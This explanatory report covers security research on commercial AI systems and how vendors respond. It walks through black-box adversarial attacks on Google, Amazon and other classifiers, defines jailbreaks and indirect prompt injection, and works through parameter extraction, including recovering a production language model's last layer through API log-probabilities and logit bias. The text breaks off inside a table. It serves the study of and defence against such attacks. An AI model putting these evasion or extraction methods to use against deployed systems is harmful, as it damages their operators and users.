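# Public security research on commercial AI systems and how companies respond

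## What counts as a public attack on a company's AI system

Public security research on commercial AI means attacking an AI product that a company sells and then publishing the results. In December 2017, for example, four researchers at MIT altered a photograph of skiers so that people still saw skiers but Google's image-labelling service, Cloud Vision, labelled it a dog. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) described this as the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed machine-learning system. The attack was targeted because the researchers chose the wrong label beforehand.

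Researchers have since carried out similar attacks on chatbots and on assistants that read people's email. The customs for reporting such findings come from ordinary software security, which is decades older. Many disputes between researchers and AI companies begin when those customs don't fit AI systems.

### What an attacker can see and do

Google runs the Cloud Vision model on its own servers. Customers send it a picture through an API, an interface that lets their programs make requests to the model, and get back a list of labels. Anyone with an account therefore has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's code or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

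An attacker can fool an image classifier using only the labels and scores it returns. Suppose a service labels a photograph "dog, 92%". A researcher makes fifty copies, adds a different faint speckle to each and submits them. Some copies come back at 91%, some at 93%. The researcher compares the scores to learn which speckles lower them, shifts the photograph slightly in that direction and repeats the process. After a few hundred rounds, the service may return "cat" while a person still sees the dog. Ilyas and colleagues used roughly this method against a standard research classifier and needed an average of 24,780 queries per picture. Capping queries or charging for them makes such attacks harder or more expensive, but doesn't rule them out.

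An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that has been altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or a working copy of its behaviour, by querying it. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction although its operator or user did not intend it to. It is indirect when the text sits in material the model reads, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect injection.

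### Three kinds of target

A headline saying that researchers fooled a company's AI can describe three quite different experiments.

In the clearest case, researchers attack the company's own product. The company chose the training data, trained the model and runs it for paying customers, so a successful attack bears on all three. Even then, a reported success rate may not apply to the product. Ilyas and colleagues reported a 99.2% success rate over 1,000 images on a research classifier, but for Google's product they showed only individual examples.

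Cloud companies also sell training as a service. A researcher might upload a few thousand labelled images of handwritten digits, have the company's software train a classifier on them, and then attack that classifier through the company's API. The company owns the servers and the training software, but the researcher supplied the data and chose the task, and nobody else uses the model. A successful attack is evidence that the service produces models that people can fool, but it isn't evidence about the face recogniser or content filter the company built for itself.

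The remaining route is to attack an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and infer that a commercial product would fail the same way. The inference has some support, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools others. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the researchers built their attacks on 20 stand-in models and then tried them on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images that the service had labelled correctly. They changed its top label in 91% of cases, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Testing the attacks on Cloud Vision made this a result about Google's product. The test was loose, because any change of top label counted, even a switch from "ski" to "skiing" had one occurred. Researchers who test only the open model have a hypothesis about the product, sometimes a good one, but the company may train its model differently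 or put filters around it.

### Who does the work and what they gain

Academics gain publications, and a famous target helps show that a method matters outside the laboratory. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the paper that replaced the MIT preprint, gives that reason for attacking Google's service. Universities like the attention too. In April 2017, the University of Washington's engineering department ran a news item, *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis*, on how its researchers had defeated Cloud Vision by adding noise to images. Academic credit goes mainly to the new method, so a university team has less to gain from checking later whether the company fixed anything.

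Security firms sell protection, and their published findings also advertise it. HiddenLayer, founded in Austin in 2022 to secure AI systems, is one example. Such firms have good reason to find real faults and some reason to make them sound as alarming as possible.

Independent researchers work for credit and for money from bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. They also face the most risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies. Safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules, may not cover this work, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer it. Even established researchers have limited influence over how companies respond.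 Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release, and reports that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

The companies employ their own attackers, usually called red teams. Red teams can see the parameters and code and can get a fault fixed before it reaches customers, but their employer decides what to tell the public. A rival company has the skill and computing budget to do the same work from outside. It may want to learn whether its own system shares a competitor's weakness, or to embarrass the competitor. It could also use model extraction to copy a product that cost the competitor a great deal to build. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, even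 when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### How ordinary software disclosure works

The standard account of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software makers since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the steps. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, decides how urgent it is relative to the rest of the queue, and prepares a fix, which the reporter may test. The vendor and the reporter then publish, and the organisations that run the software install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in when the vendor does not answer or when several vendors share the problem.

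In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. Full disclosure means publishing the details whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. CERT/CC objects to early publication because attackers can act on the news at once, while users can do nothing until a fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list attention, retaliation and the wish to force a quick repair among the motives for publishing anyway. The deadline in coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two positions, since it gives the company time to fix the flaw but doesn't let it prevent publication indefinitely.

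Along the way the flaw usually gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to and track a specific software vulnerability. A separate CVSS score rates its severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable stressed that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

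The database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a copy of a CVE record that shows the process working on an AI feature. A researcher who goes by joaxcar reported a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, through the company's bug bounty. The record credits joaxcar and lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to the fix in 17.6.5, and two newer release lines up to the fixes in 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can check the installed version against this list to see whether to upgrade.

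### Why AI fits the process badly

A fault in a model's behaviour is harder to confirm and locate than the one in the GitLab case. The vendor must first reproduce the reported failure. Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so the same input normally produces the same failure. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes AI systems as running instead on probabilistic rules learned from data. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards three times in ten may fail when the company's engineer tries it, even if neither side has made a mistake. There is also no faulty line of code to point to. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software flaws, but can be easy to exploit.

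Reports also tend to omit details an engineer would need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, because the same model may be available through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms have a field for only one of these details, the model's name.

Prompt injection is also hard to fix. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. According to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, training a model to favour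 its instructions, or marking some text as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The news site The Record reported that the agency expects the risk to remain however well a company builds its product. The agency advises limiting what the model can do.

Jailbreaks raise a similar doubt, but people disagree about how serious the problem is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Blocking one leaves the others working. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a report can help a developer block much more than the single prompt it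 contains.

Whether an unwanted output counts as a flaw depends heavily on the definition used. CERT/CC includes any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak fits that definition well enough if a company's rules on dangerous content count as security policy. The CVE Program's definition is narrower. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a weakness must break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, concludes that adversarial examples, jailbreaks and model extraction almost never qualify as flaws in a model. It argues that the model is doing the calculation it learned to do, that every similar model is open to the same attack, and that assigning a CVE number to one of them would help nobody fix it. If anything deserves a CVE,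 in NVIDIA's view, it is the surrounding application that let the hostile queries through. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor, because those particular parameters are distinct and users can identify and replace them.

This argument is persuasive about CVE numbering, because a CVE announcing that image classifiers can make mistakes gives an administrator nothing to install. It is less persuasive about who should act, because it assumes that the application has a remedy to apply, and the NCSC says no complete remedy exists for prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also describe an opposing view that considers only the outcome, so that any command that leaks private data has exploited a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. British officials have leaned towards treating safeguard bypasses like other security problems.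 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported in September 2025 that the NCSC and the government's AI Security Institute thought bug bounties for bypasses could be useful in the way that disclosure is for regular software.

Companies do not agree on what counts as an attack on an AI system. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Where policies addressed them, model extraction was in scope 90% of the time, adversarial examples 80%, prompt injection 71% and jailbreaking 27%.

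Even an undisputed flaw has to be reported to someone, and a weakness in a widely used method may have no obvious owner. A new reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, sends one report to many recipients at once, and CERT/CC can issue CVEs for flaws reported through it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That helps when somebody can name the affected products. CERT/CC once warned in a published notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters, is vulnerable to adversarial examples. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), now a web edition that the centre keeps revising, describes how staff tried to work out whom to tell. They considered the people who wrote the original paper on gradient descent, who could publish another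 paper but could not repair anyone's product. Developers who use the method could fix their products, but CERT/CC had no easy way to learn who they were.

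## Fooling commercial image, speech and text classifiers

CERT/CC's warning covers every classifier trained by gradient descent because the mathematics used to train such a model also helps an attacker fool it. The gradient lists, for each pixel in a picture, how much the model's score for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker can use it to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Google can compute the gradient exactly for its own classifier, but a customer who sees only labels and scores cannot.

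Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers found two ways around this obstacle. They trained their own model and used its gradient, or they estimated the gradient of the company's model from its outputs. Others got similar results without gradients, using misspellings and sticky tape. The success rates apply to the versions tested, and the products have since changed. Google had replaced one of the services by 2018 and later updated another.

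### Training a substitute model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, began by creating something to attack. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically. After 36 hours MetaMind gave them a classifier that read 94.97% of digits correctly. They had only black-box access to it, with labels but no scores. They then put themselves in the position of an outsider:

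1. They wrote 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad.
2. They sent these to MetaMind's classifier and recorded the labels.
3. They trained their own neural network, the substitute, on the pictures and labels.
4. For each picture, they used the substitute to work out which pixel changes would most affect the label, and made a new picture shifted in that direction. This doubled the collection. They sent the new pictures to MetaMind for labels and retrained the substitute.
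5. After six rounds of this they had 6,400 pictures. They then altered ordinary digits to fool the substitute, and sent the altered digits to MetaMind.

The fourth step matters because it spends queries where the label is about to change. When the researchers used random noise to pick new pictures, the substitute failed to learn. For the final alteration they used a simple rule:

altered picture = original + ε × sign(gradient of the substitute's error)

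The attack raises or lowers every pixel's brightness by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the substitute model's error. The researchers set ε to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is noticeable, but a person can still read the digit.

MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of these pictures, although the substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly. A second substitute, whose training started from 150 digits in the standard test collection, raised the figure to 84.24%. A substitute can be inaccurate and still useful, as long as its boundaries between digits are in roughly the same places as the target's. Model extraction, which aims to copy the target faithfully, is harder.

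Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. With a simpler substitute and 800 queries, they got error rates of 96.19% on Amazon and 88.94% on Google. Both models already misread about 8% of unaltered digits, so the alterations caused most but not all of these errors. The researchers told all three companies, and the paper reports no reply. They had attacked only models in their own account, not the companies' own classifiers, and pointed out that this did no damage.

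The researchers also tried to defend the model on Google's platform by adding a large batch of adversarial examples to its training data, but the error rate under attack rose to 100%. The technique works properly only if the software generates fresh examples at every step of training, which Google's service did not let customers do in 2016. When the researchers did this on their own computer, the share of adversarial pictures made with the substitute that also fooled the defended model fell to 1.31% at the same ε.

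Transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer from a model trained on a large and varied set of photographs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* cites an earlier attack on Clarifai, an image-recognition company, in which only 18% of such targeted examples transferred. The MIT researchers wanted Google's service to return "dog", so they queried Google's model directly instead of relying on transfer.

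### Estimating the gradient from scores

Comparing the scores of faintly speckled copies amounts to estimating the gradient. The MIT group submitted each speckle pattern twice, once added to the picture and once subtracted. They then multiplied each pattern by the difference between its two scores and averaged the results:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here x is the picture, P is the score for the target label, each uᵢ is a random pattern with one number per pixel, n is the number of patterns, and σ is a small number that keeps the patterns faint.

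Take a picture with only two pixels, both at brightness 0.50. Let σ be 0.01 and use two patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker sends four pictures:

| Pixels submitted | "Dog" score |
|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 0.49, 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.27 |

The score differs by 0.02 between adding and subtracting (1, 1), and by 0.06 between adding and subtracting (1, −1). Multiplying each pattern by its difference and adding the results gives (0.08, −0.04), and dividing by 2 × 2 × 0.01 gives (2, −1). The attacker now knows to brighten the first pixel and darken the second. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and measures again, keeping every pixel within a chosen distance of its original value.

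The gradient estimate is rough for a real photograph, because the patterns are random and far fewer than the pixels. But it needs far fewer queries than testing pixels separately, which would take 536,406 queries per gradient for a colour picture 299 pixels square. The MIT group used batches of 50 altered pictures.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the service returns. On a research classifier that returned a score for every label, the median attack took 11,550 queries. When the attackers could see only the top label and its score, it took 49,624. When they could see only a ranked list of labels without scores, they repeatedly added random noise and checked how well the wanted label kept its place in the list. This took 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as when every score was visible, and still succeeded 90% of the time.

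Google Cloud Vision fell between these cases. It returned a varying number of labels, with scores that did not behave like probabilities. "Dog" was not among the labels for the photograph of skiers, so there was no dog score to raise. The researchers therefore started from a photograph of a dog. At each step, they moved it as far towards the skiing photograph as they could while keeping "dog" among the labels, then used the estimated gradient to raise the dog score again. In the finished picture, no pixel differed from the skiing photograph by more than a tenth of the full range. Google's service labelled it "dog" at 91% and "snow" at 84%.

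*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one picture took about 170 steps and 20,000 queries. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand queries, they would have cost about $30. An attacker with a valuable target could afford that, but might have trouble sending 20,000 near-identical pictures without anyone noticing.

LabSix, the MIT students' research group, published the result in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) and invited readers to download the pictures and try them on Google's demonstration page. Neither that announcement nor the coverage in IEEE Spectrum includes a response from Google. Attackers who will accept any wrong label now need far fewer queries. The 2022 attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* used stand-in models and needed about three queries per image, compared with eight for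 a similar earlier attack.

### Ordinary image edits

Some commercial classifiers failed under simpler attacks. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) edited 100 photographs of cats in ways that need only a few lines of standard image-processing code. They added random grain, scattered black and white specks, rotated the picture, or kept only one colour channel. They sent the results to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and counted an attack as successful whenever the top label was no longer "cat".

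At suitable settings, the two kinds of noise fooled Google's, Microsoft's and Clarifai's classifiers almost every time. Amazon's classifier still labelled more than half of the edited pictures correctly, and Goodman and Wei guessed that it cleaned up images before classifying them. They also blended each cat picture with a busy background, and all four services failed almost completely once the cat made up only 10% to 20% of the blend.

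Microsoft's service had recognised only 58 of the 100 cats before anyone edited them. If the success rate counts all 100 pictures, as the description of the test suggests, the other 42 counted as failures from the start. Both authors worked at Baidu, which sells competing services and was not among the companies tested. Their proposed defences were as simple as the attacks. They trained their own classifier on rotated and grey pictures and filtered out noise beforehand, which worked against the edits they already knew about.

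Websites use content detectors to block uploads, so attackers have more reason to fool them than to fool a classifier that recognizes cats. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested detectors sold by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They collected 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians and, for each detector, kept only the images it flagged correctly. Before any were altered, Microsoft's detector missed 46 of the 100 pornographic images, and Google's missed 70 of the 100 violent ones. Bias audits of commercial face recognition in the same period also measured errors on unaltered photographs.

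Ordinary edits got close to 100% of the remaining images past the detectors. The rate was this high partly because the researchers kept increasing the specks or the brightness until the detector failed. One edit reduced pictures to pure black and white, which also made the contents much harder for people to see.

Li and colleagues also designed subtler attacks that change only the relevant part of the picture. In one, a separate model finds the outline of the person. The attacker paints over that area with the average background colour so that the detector doesn't flag the image, then restores the original pixels in batches for as long as the image remains unflagged. This worked on between 36% and 91% of images, depending on the company and the subject. The abstract gives a rate above 90% for attacks of this type, but that holds only for the most favourable cases. The whole study used only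 the free allowances that the companies offer new customers. Li and colleagues describe the companies' responses to their reports as "very active and positive acknowledgements", which doesn't show whether any detector improved.

### Misspelled insults and hidden voice commands

In February 2017 Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The New York Times planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators. Within days, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed that typing errors could lower the scores of nine sample phrases from Perspective's website. Misspelling "stupid" as "stuipd" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. Adding a full stop inside the word "stupid" lowered another phrase's score from 86% to 2%.

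Random errors often failed to fool Perspective, so an attacker had to experiment. However, a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so a troll could build up a dictionary of them. Perspective also rated harmless text as toxic, giving "It's not stupid and wrong" a score of 83%. This suggests that it was responding to particular words with little regard for the rest of the sentence. Hosseini and colleagues suggested adding a spelling checker, which risked more false alarms, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly failed the filter.

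Perspective's developers had already described it as early-stage research. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) credits public criticism for large improvements to it over the first three years. After a later update, *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) used a new set of test phrases and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. It tested different weaknesses, so its result doesn't show whether the old misspellings still worked.

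Speech systems were harder to attack. A voice assistant processes sound in several stages, and an attack recording has to work after a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) first tried the substitute method that had worked on handwritten digits. After about 5,100 queries, only 25% of their recordings fooled Google's speech service.

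They did much better with two models. For each company's online transcription service, they trained a small substitute model with about 1,500 queries, using varied clips of commands generated by text-to-speech software. They paired this with a more advanced open-source speech recogniser that had no connection to the target, and used both to craft sounds that hid a command, for example inside music. They then played the sounds to Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana, assuming that each device used much the same recogniser as its maker's online service. At least one recording worked for 98% of the commands. Listeners recruited online could not identify any of the commands after one hearing.

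A recording counted as working if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 attempts, with the loudspeaker no more than two metres away. A recording that only just met this standard would be an unreliable way to unlock one particular door, but an attacker who played it in a radio broadcast, a possibility the researchers raise, would need only a small share of the listening devices to obey. Chen and colleagues had contacted the companies and were still waiting for answers when the paper appeared.

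Later attacks needed less access to the target. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) describes recordings made without any feedback from the target, which succeeded 52% of the time on average across five companies' assistants, including Apple's Siri. Physical difficulties remained, and *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) notes that the added sound loses energy as it travels through air and that an attacker who hides a command in a song cannot predict when anyone will play it.

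### Stickers and tape on the road

Mistakes are more dangerous in driver assistance, where a misread sign can cause a crash. In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported that a Tesla on Autopilot had mistaken a few small stickers on the road for a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

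In February 2020 the security firm McAfee reported that a short strip of black tape could fool 2016 Teslas, whose cameras used technology from the supplier Mobileye. McAfee's researchers put the tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The car read the sign as 85 mph and, with its automatic speed control on, began to accelerate. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye months earlier, and neither planned to change the older cars. Mobileye said that newer versions of its system could handle such signs, and that a person might have misread this one too.

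Each of these demonstrations involved one manufacturer's cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether laboratory attacks would work on a wider range of consumer cars. They rented or borrowed four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They then recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the camera, and made two versions of each with different substitute models. Some cars recognised only one type of sign, which left 30 combinations to test. The researchers drove past each sign three times.

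In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other research models. One attack, which in its original paper had transferred 89.8% of the time and fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

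Wang and colleagues think one reason is that some cars remember signs they have detected. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. Stickers must therefore hide a sign from such a car every time the car might recognise it. If a car has ten independent chances to read a sign, and the stickers work nine times out of ten, they will hide the sign on all ten chances only 35% of the time. The same memory helps a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. If the fake has a 10% chance of fooling the car each time, it will succeed on 65% of approaches.

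Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop sign was one of the three with a memory, and the car without one was never fooled. The researchers also tested the cars in easy conditions, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and did not try fake signs on them. They estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model each from four of them.

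The researchers reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer. Under an agreement made during disclosure, the paper lists five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without identifying the four the researchers tested. Owners of these models therefore cannot tell from the paper whether theirs is the one that can miss a stop sign.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

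When the MIT group fooled Cloud Vision in 2017, one of its members told IEEE Spectrum that there had been no notable incidents yet. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that the field had concentrated on the wrong threat. They wrote that real attackers use simple tactics and that companies have reasonably put other defences first.

In slides for a February 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers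 found decades-old evasion tricks.

They also described Facebook's spam filter, in which a message must pass several layers that mix machine learning with other checks. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with repeated queries, and the final verdict is delayed, so an attacker would find it hard to estimate a gradient. Academic papers usually count an attacker's queries and ignore the time spent. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

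*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same objection to systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders cannot query these systems or see their gradients, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't adjust them freely. According to the paper, blind changes, made without knowledge of the model, are the more practical attack.

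The objection is convincing about gradients, but it doesn't show that the classifiers are safe. The incident database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a spammer whose picture gets through has no reason to report it. The phishing sample contained only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector into a confident wrong answer. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

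Many of the attacks on commercial products didn't need gradients. Anyone can put a full stop in the middle of an insult or add specks to a photograph. Goodman and Wei cite a study that found people already using explicit images in illicit online promotions, altered with visible noise and distortion that defeated content detectors. More elaborate attacks can also replace gradients with trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, and models an attacker who runs much the same search by making random changes and keeping the best.

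The 6.67% average in the traffic-sign results is less reassuring if an attacker can choose which car model to target. Instead of putting stickers on a sign and waiting for whatever car comes past, the attacker can rent that model, try several published attacks in an empty car park, and use only the one that works every time. Companies that sell access to a classifier give attackers the same chance to rehearse, since anyone with an account can keep testing until something gets through. Attackers have much less opportunity to practise on Facebook's spam filter or a private network monitor.

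## Extracting model parameters and training data through public interfaces

Papernot and colleagues needed only a rough copy of a digit classifier to fool the original. With the same kind of access through public interfaces, other researchers have recovered information that companies keep secret, including exact parameters and passages of training text. Parameters are valuable because training a model is expensive. Training text can include a person's phone number or most of a copyrighted novel. Companies have found parameters easier to protect than training text.

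### Solving for a simple model

By 2016 Amazon, Google and the smaller company BigML sold model training as a service. Google and BigML also let customers who had trained a model charge other people for each query to it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a buyer could reconstruct such a model from a few of its answers and then stop paying for queries.

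Their simplest target was logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of input values, w the list of weights and β the constant. The attacker chooses x, sees the confidence score, and inverts the function that produced it to recover w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in w and β. A model with d weights has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

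Suppose a model takes two facts as input. The query (0, 0) returns 0.27, which corresponds to a total of −1, so the constant is −1. The query (1, 0) returns 0.73, a total of 1, so the first weight is 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.12, a total of −2, so the second weight is −1. These three queries reveal the whole model, no matter how many loans the owner trained it on.

On public datasets, this attack needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. On Amazon's live service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds. BigML's models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions, so the researchers had no equation to solve. But each end point of a tree tended to have its own precise confidence score, which they used to recognise where an input had ended up. They then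 changed one feature of the input at a time to work out the tree's questions. Copying one tree took 1,150 queries, and another took 4,013. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

Tramèr and colleagues had trained the target models in their own accounts, as Papernot and colleagues did, and they told the services about the attacks in February 2016. The obvious defence was to return a label without a confidence score. They found that this could raise the number of queries needed a hundredfold, but they could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model.

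A stolen copy is also useful for further attacks, because the attacker can query it without limit. In one experiment, researchers copied a face recogniser trained on pictures of 40 people and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40. The attack took about 41,000 queries, whereas reconstructing the faces through the API alone would have taken around 800,000.

The method becomes impractical for large models. Copying a small neural network almost perfectly took 11,125 queries for 2,225 unknown parameters, or five per parameter. At that rate, a language model with seven billion parameters would need 35 billion queries, and the equation-solving software might still reach a wrong answer. Later researchers copied somewhat deeper networks by changing the input very slightly and measuring the change in the output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et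 al., 2024) explains why this doesn't work on a commercial language model. Such a model takes words as input, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. It also contains components that the earlier methods can't handle, is orders of magnitude larger than any network they had copied, and returns only rounded scores.

### Measuring the last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore aimed at one layer. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The last layer is a grid of parameters, W, that turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits:

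logits = W × hidden vector

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. The 100,000 scores are therefore combinations of only a few thousand underlying numbers, and someone who sees the scores can find out how many underlying numbers there are.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two. Its last layer scores "cat" with the first hidden number, "dog" with the second, "fish" with their sum, and "bird" with the first minus the second. Three prompts give these results:

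| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| C | (4, −3) | 4 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

The attacker sees only the four scores in each row. Row C equals three times row A minus twice row B in every column. Any fourth prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is two, which is the width of the model.

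The same argument holds at full size. If Q is the table of responses and H the table of hidden vectors, then Q = W × H, and the rank of Q cannot exceed the width. The rank equals the width if the attacker sends enough varied prompts and W has no redundant columns. Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the responses vary in each independent direction. Beyond the true width, the variation drops sharply to the level of rounding noise. They tested the method on six open models whose widths are public, and five of the estimates were within one of the true width. For the sixth model, the small version of GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

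The responses also reveal most of the information in W. In the toy model, rows A and B list two numbers for each token, (2, 1) for "cat" and (1, 3) for "dog". Together these pairs form the last layer with its two columns mixed together. An outsider can't undo the mixing, because a model with the mixed layer and correspondingly adjusted hidden vectors would give identical answers.

No company returned complete logits, but OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the logits, for the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model from using certain words. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token and subtracted the boost.

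| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
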